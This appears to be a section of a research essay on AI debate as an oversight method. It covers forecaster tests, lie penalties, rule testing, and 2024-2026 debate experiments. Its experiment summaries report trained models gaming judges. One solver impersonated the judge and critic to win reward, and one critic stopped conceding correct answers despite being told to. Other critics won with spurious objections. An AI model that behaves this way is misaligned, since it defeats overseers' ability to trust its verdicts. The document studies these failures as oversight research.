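In a debate, the closest equivalent to a coordinated fault is a set of falsehoods that all help the same side. Honest debaters can produce such a set because they look harder for evidence on their own side and check it less. If 80% of a debater's honest errors favour him, six errors will all do so 26% of the time, compared with 1.6% if each were equally likely to help or hurt him. Ben's time of 9:10 for the warning also favoured him, because an earlier warning made it more likely that the ferry sailed after it.

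### Testing one expert or two

A judge who forgives honest uncertainty also risks rewarding people who know nothing. Economists have studied this risk in tests that compare an expert's forecasts with what then happens. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if such a test ends after a fixed time and almost always passes experts who know the true probabilities, whatever those are, someone who knows nothing can pass it just as reliably.

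Suppose a judge tests forecasts of rain for a single day, and an expert who knows the chance of rain must pass at least 90% of the time. The judge then cannot fail anyone who forecasts a 50% chance, whether or not it rains, because an expert who correctly gave that forecast would fail too often. So an ignorant person can say 50% and always pass.

For longer tests, Sandroni's argument treats the situation as a game between the forecaster and Nature:

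1. Suppose Nature first chooses how the data will arise, possibly at random, and the forecaster learns the method. He can announce the true probabilities and pass with high probability.
2. In a finite game of this kind, it makes no difference who has to commit himself first, as long as both may randomise. This is the minimax theorem.
3. So there is a randomised way of forecasting that passes with the same high probability whatever Nature does, and using it requires no knowledge of the data.

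The theorem depends on how lenient the test must be. A test that required confident, usually correct forecasts would fail an ignorant person, but it would also fail an honest expert on a subject where nobody can be confident. The theorem also may not apply if the judge already knows something about the true probabilities and can rule out some possibilities.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that the situation changes if one of two experts is informed. The judge multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened, and prefers the expert with the larger product. Either this identifies the informed expert with high probability, or the other expert's forecasts were close to the truth in nearly every period, in which case choosing him does little harm. Suppose the informed expert correctly says each day that there is an 80% chance of rain, while the other always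 says 50%. If it rains on 16 days out of 20, the informed expert's product is 47 times as large. Whatever the other expert does, the chance that his product ever becomes 20 times as large as the informed expert's is at most 1 in 20.

A debate has two speakers, so its judge can make a similar comparison. If she randomly checks 20 claims from each of the earlier honest side and liar, the liar has more exposed falsehoods 98.5% of the time, the two tie 1.2% of the time, and the honest side has more only 0.3% of the time. Both error rates are lower than under the three-strikes rule. But if both sides are honest and each gets 2% of its claims wrong, one will have more exposed falsehoods in 48% of debates, and a judge who always ruled against that side would punish an honest debater. Comparison works when the judge has good reason to think that exactly one side is dishonest. The theorem makes a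 similar assumption, that one expert knows the truth.

### When an error stays on the record

Punishing a speaker for an error does not undo the damage it did to the debate. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models what happens if nobody can undo it. Two debaters hold views on three propositions, so there are eight possible combinations of true and false, one of which is correct. Each argument rules out some combinations. For example, "If the first two are true, so is the third" rules out the combination in which only the third is false. When an argument rules out a debater's combination, the debater moves to the nearest one still available.

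Only an invalid argument rules out the correct combination, and the model treats mistakes and deceptions the same. Once the debaters accept an invalid argument, they can never both be right about everything, because nothing in the model restores a position. If each accepted argument had an independent 2% chance of being invalid, 30 arguments would rule out the correct combination 45% of the time, the same figure as for the honest debater at the start.

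Without errors, accuracy was highest for debates of any length when both sides kept making arguments that refuted their own current positions. With errors, this strategy did worse in long debates than strategies that reach a stalemate, because each further argument is another chance to abandon a true position. Handfield and his co-authors assumed that debaters want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. When errors were common, refusing to debate was the best choice over much of the range they studied, although debaters who refused had only half of their beliefs correct on average.

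The model has no judge, winner or penalty, so it does not test whether punishing falsehoods helps. Its results depend heavily on the assumption that an accepted argument is final. They support letting debaters reopen a point when someone finds an error in it, whether or not the error was honest. Withdrawal with repair does this, because it does not depend on what the speaker believed.

### Liars who plead error

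The obvious objection to these remedies is that liars will use them too. If a rule excuses every sincere mistake, a liar only has to seem sincere to be excused, for example by saying that he misread his notes. He will also prefer lies that look like honest mistakes.

How serious this is depends on what happens after the excuse. Suppose Ana has a 20% chance of winning honestly and a 60% chance if she tells a lie that nobody exposes:

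| What happens if Ben exposes the lie | Her chance of winning if he exposes 75% of such lies | Exposure rate above which lying stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| The judge strikes it out and Ana returns to 20% | 30% | None |
| The judge strikes it out and halves her chance to 10% | 22.5% | 80% |
| She loses the debate | 15% | 67% |

The objection is therefore correct about complete forgiveness. If the worst that can happen to Ana is a return to where she started, she can only gain by lying. Each harsher rule deters her at a lower exposure rate, but one mistake cuts an honest debater's 60% chance to 30% under the second rule and to zero under the third.

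A judge could spare some honest debaters by letting anyone correct a claim freely before an opponent challenges it and imposing a moderate penalty for corrections after that. Ben would then face no penalty for his correction. A liar who withdrew his lie before any challenge would give up what he hoped to gain from it, and one who waited would be penalized if Ben found the lie. Honest debaters who learn of their errors from an opponent would still face some penalty.

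Keeping a record across debates would help more. A liar who tells his allowed two lies in each of ten debates will have 20 falsehoods on his record if the judges expose them all. Over the same ten debates, an honest debater who is checked 20 times per debate and makes mistakes 2% of the time will have about four, and fewer than one in 1,000 such debaters will have twelve or more. Developers training an AI system can easily keep such a record because the system takes part in very many debates. A record doesn't help against a witness who testifies only once, and it comes too late to correct the verdicts a liar has already won.

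## Testing whether a set of rules tracks truth

How harsh a penalty for falsehood should be depends on factors such as how often judges expose lies and how often honest debaters make mistakes. Rule-makers can't know these rates in advance, so they have to measure them by running debates on questions whose answers somebody already knows. The questions should include the types on which rules are most likely to fail.

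### Questions on which the right answer can lose

Kovařík and Carey used a model to show that the correct answer can lose even if nobody lies, because the judge may hear only part of the evidence. They described several types of question where this can happen.

Some questions require a longer argument from one side than from the other. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether ten switches are all on, and each switch is as likely to be on as off. In fact they are all on. The debater who says so has to reveal all ten, while his opponent can spend her turns on irrelevant facts. If each debater has eight turns, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 25%, because two switches are still unrevealed. If one switch had been off, the opponent could have won in a single turn by revealing it.

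On other questions, whoever spoke last is ahead. Suppose each of the ten switches has only a 1% chance of being on, and the question is whether an even number are on. The judge starts out 91% sure that the number is even. When one debater reveals a switch that is on, she becomes 92% sure that the number is odd, and when the other reveals a second one, she becomes 93% sure that it is even.

A debater can also stall. He reveals an unlikely problem with his opponent's answer, and she has to reveal an equally unlikely fact that removes it. If his objection takes one turn and her explanation takes three, he can use up her time.

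Reversing the speaking order tests the rules even when nobody knows the answer. In Kovařík and Carey's model, if the reversal moves the judge's final probability by 40 points, an answer at least 20 points from the truth can win, even between perfect debaters. But rules that pass this test can still fail to track truth. Suppose Ana has three independent pieces of evidence that each quadruple the odds in her favour, and Ben has ten that each double the odds in his. A judge who began undecided and heard everything would favour Ben by 16 to 1. If each side has time for only three pieces, she favours Ana by 8 to 1, whoever speaks first.

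### Changing one rule at a time

To compare two rules, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers, including some of the difficult types above.
2. Choose the debaters and the judge, and use the same ones throughout.
3. Run every question under two sets of rules that differ in one respect, such as whether the first exposed falsehood or the third loses the debate.
4. Plant honest errors at a known rate.
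5. Record how often the verdict is correct, the honest-punishment rate and the liar-escape rate.

A tester plants an honest error by making a debater believe something false. In the ferry debate, he could change 9:20 to 9:10 in Ben's copy of the coastguard's log, and Ben would then say 9:10 in good faith. If the tester alters 2% of the entries in honest debaters' documents, he knows which false statements came from his changes and can count how often the judge punishes the speakers for them. To find the liar-escape rate, he gives other debaters accurate documents and a wrong answer to defend, and allows them to lie. A statement that contradicts the debater's own documents is usually a lie but sometimes a misreading.

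To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 900 debates under each rule. To have the same chance at the same level of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% in the share of honest debaters who are punished, the tester needs about 750 honest debaters under each rule.

Keeping the debaters fixed shows how a rule affects the judge's decisions. But a penalty also changes what debaters say, so the tester should then let them practise under each rule for the same length of time and measure again.

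A new version of Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, described in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, comes close to this design. The judge saw four of the 36 squares in a picture. One program named the digit and revealed two squares to support its answer. A second program then revealed two squares to undermine it. Again, neither could misreport what it revealed. The researchers varied what the second program had to do, and retrained the judge for each rule:

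| What the second program had to do | Judge named the right digit | First program named the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Only attack | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Name a digit before revealing its squares | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| Name a digit after all four squares were visible | 87.8% | 88.1% |

When the second program had to name a digit early, its best choice was often the digit the first program had named. Neither program then gained anything by revealing useful squares, so the judge learned little, even though the first program's answers were slightly better than under the other rules. A tester therefore has to decide whether he cares about the accuracy of the judge's verdicts or of the first program's answers. Someone who needs reliable verdicts would reject this rule, but someone who only wants to train a program to answer correctly might choose it.

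A test of the rules also needs a baseline without an opponent. When one program chose all four squares, the judge was right 95.8% of the time, more often than under any of the debate rules.

### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments used stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges of human debates were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. A program compared their quotations with the story and showed the judge which ones matched. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, up from 60% and 48% without help. In both experiments, the researchers assigned the sides, so a debater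 with the wrong answer could not concede.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained to win. But judges did almost as well, at about 77%, when they heard from two advisers who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's arguments. Either the debaters refuted each other badly or judges gained little from the refutations. The benefit may have come mostly from hearing evidence for both answers.

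### Judges who can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes this advantage by showing the judge everything the debaters see. One language model solves a programming or logic problem, a copy of it acts as critic and says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems.

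They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions with a score for recognising wrong ones. A judge who approved everything when 60.8% of solutions were correct would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table lists the stronger model first in each pair. In the table, an adviser is a solver that argues for its own solution without a critic.

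| Task | Models | Solution only | Adviser | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
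| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat an adviser in five of the eight rows. In mathematics, the adviser is a poor baseline because advisers persuaded judges to approve wrong solutions. The gpt-oss judge did as well after reading only the solution as it did after a full debate, and the smallest judge did worse after a debate. Debate clearly helped in only four rows when compared with reading the solution alone.

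Where debate helped, most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This suggests that the judges were adopting the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues suspected this too, because their judges did far worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong.

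A reader objected that a critic who is allowed to agree is just part of a grading system, and that debate should be tested with opponents who have to win. The objection is fair and limits the result, but a critic who can agree is also closer to an honest debater than one who must always attack.

### Selecting and training debaters to win

A critic who gains by winning may behave differently from one who just gives an opinion. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, studied this without retraining any models. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the team generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then picked the ones that did best with the judge. This method, called best-of-N, gives a rough idea of what training would reward.

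Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy. Allowing a reply to the critic helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

The critics also made what look like honest errors. They had to write without thinking first, so they often announced flaws, realised they were mistaken, and only then found a real one. The team noticed that the judge had become suspicious of the critic by then. A strict lie penalty would have made this worse by rejecting a correct criticism because of mistakes the critic had already withdrawn.

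Other researchers trained debaters by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In a 2026 experiment described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues had one model solve mathematics problems, a critic attack the solutions, and a weaker model judge them. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to harder problems, because the researchers used problems that their model could already nearly solve and limited how long it could reason.

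Google DeepMind's own experiment, published in August 2026, used harder competition problems and a stronger model. A single model learned to play both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

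Without Bob, Alice learned to please the judge instead of solving the problem. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

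This experiment also shows that scoring can override instructions to concede. In one version, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he lost points for every vote for Alice. He behaved the same way whether they told him to be fair or to attack. Similarly, when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she soon learned during training to give correct ones.

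No rule punished Bob for lying. He lost points only for losing votes, writing too much or using the wrong format. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* defends this on the grounds that developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the debate, so Bob's lies don't matter if Alice learns to withstand them. That is reasonable for training, but it would not help someone who has to rely on the verdict of a single debate. The defence also depends on limiting how much Bob can write. Without a limit, he won on almost every problem and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

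### A failed test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the protocol in which one side, the prover, splits a claim and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the parts. They used questions about long texts and two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. Larger models checked the final claims by majority vote. Training penalised the estimator for inaccurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding parts where the estimator was wrong.

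The theory predicts that such rewards favour a truthful prover, but Guan and Hou report that debate "consistently fails" to produce truthful reasoning. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. In the runs without training, some debates seemed to have perfectly accurate probabilities, but only because the estimator had given no valid number to score.

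Guan and Hou conclude that training can fail to find a good solution even when the rules have one in theory. They argue that small models are not the only cause. But the theorem assumes that the prover can find stable arguments and that the estimator responds almost perfectly, and a model this small may do neither. The result is a strong reason not to rely on the theorem alone, though it is weak evidence about how the protocol would work with today's best models.

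### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared judges instead of debaters. The researchers recruited 507 people for several experiments and tested eight AI models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned answers to questions about little-known technologies, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges answered before and after the debate, and about half of the people started with a false belief about the general topic.

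| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Another group of people heard from a single adviser, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

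The human judges' improvement is encouraging but smaller than it looks, because there were only two possible answers and tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The AI judges mostly knew the answers already, so they had less room to improve. When the researchers told half of them to hold false beliefs, so that they also started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to 60.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51%. The result therefore depends on the model more than the title suggests. The researchers also wrote the "correct" answers themselves without having experts check them, so a judge who was right could have been marked wrong.

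The way judges combine their verdicts also affects accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Forcing panels of three identical AI judges to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### What the experiments punished

The main experiments of 2026 differed in what debaters could concede and what cost them points:

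| Experiment | Could a debater concede? | Did anyone check statements for the judge? | What cost a debater points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Yes, the critic could agree | No | Nothing, as nobody trained the models |
| Arcadia Alignment | No, the critic argued against each solution | No | A worse score from the judge |
| Wells and colleagues | Conceding earned nothing | No | Losing |
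| Google DeepMind | Yes, but it cost votes | No | Losing votes, excess length, bad format |
| Guan and Hou | No | Yes, larger models checked the final claim | Inaccurate probabilities, for the estimator |
| Carro and colleagues | No | No | Nothing, as nobody trained the models |

None of these experiments varied the penalty for falsehood while keeping everything else the same, and none planted honest errors, so they don't show whether a strict lie penalty is better than a milder one. The closest attempt was a side experiment at Google DeepMind, in which Bob earned points for leading the judge to the correct verdict instead of for beating Alice. He learned very slowly. He learned well in another version, where he only had to say whether a solution was correct, so his difficulty was in persuading the judge. The side experiment rewarded correct verdicts rather than true statements, so Bob could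 still have earned points by lying.

### Rules from competitive debate

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a proposal published in May 2026, recommends borrowing rules from American school and college debating. It responds to the experiments in which critics saved their best criticism for the last turn, when nobody could answer it. In policy debate, a format for teams of two, speakers may not introduce new arguments in their final speeches. The side defending the proposition speaks first and last, and opponents cross-examine each other between the opening speeches.

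Two former competitive debaters who now work on AI debate doubted that these rules would help. Human debaters have learned to exploit them, for example by reading at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments and using phrases that judges like. Requiring each side to present its whole case at the start also rules out arguments too long to write out.

One narrower proposal would let a debater make a new argument late in the debate only in reply to something new. This would stop a critic from holding back an objection until the end, without preventing an honest debater from answering a point he has just heard. Nobody has yet shown that the rule improves verdicts, but it would be easy to test. A tester could run the same debates with and without the rule, in both speaking orders, to see whether it shrinks the last speaker's advantage.

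### Signs that a rule is failing

A tester can't always wait for a full comparison, and in real use the correct answers may not be known. The experiments suggest several things to watch for in these cases.

The clearest sign that rules are failing to track truth is that judges become more confident, or approve more answers, while accuracy falls. This happened when Google DeepMind trained Alice without a critic. Carro and colleagues also found that a single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate. Detecting this requires some questions with known answers, so a developer should keep mixing them in during training. On those questions, confident verdicts should also be right more often than other verdicts. Among people who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

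Another sign is that the participants say less of substance. During training without a critic, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates about code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. To test a penalty on falsehood, the tester should count the checkable claims that honest debaters make. If that number falls when the penalty rises, the debaters are protecting themselves by saying less.

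Verdicts may also start to depend on trivial slips. Google DeepMind's Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, although this rarely won him a majority of the votes. When the judge was weaker, Bob's valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes. A tester can measure this effect directly by running each debate twice, with and without a harmless error planted in the honest debater's documents, and counting how many verdicts change. Some will change by chance, so he should also repeat debates with no planted error and compare the two counts.
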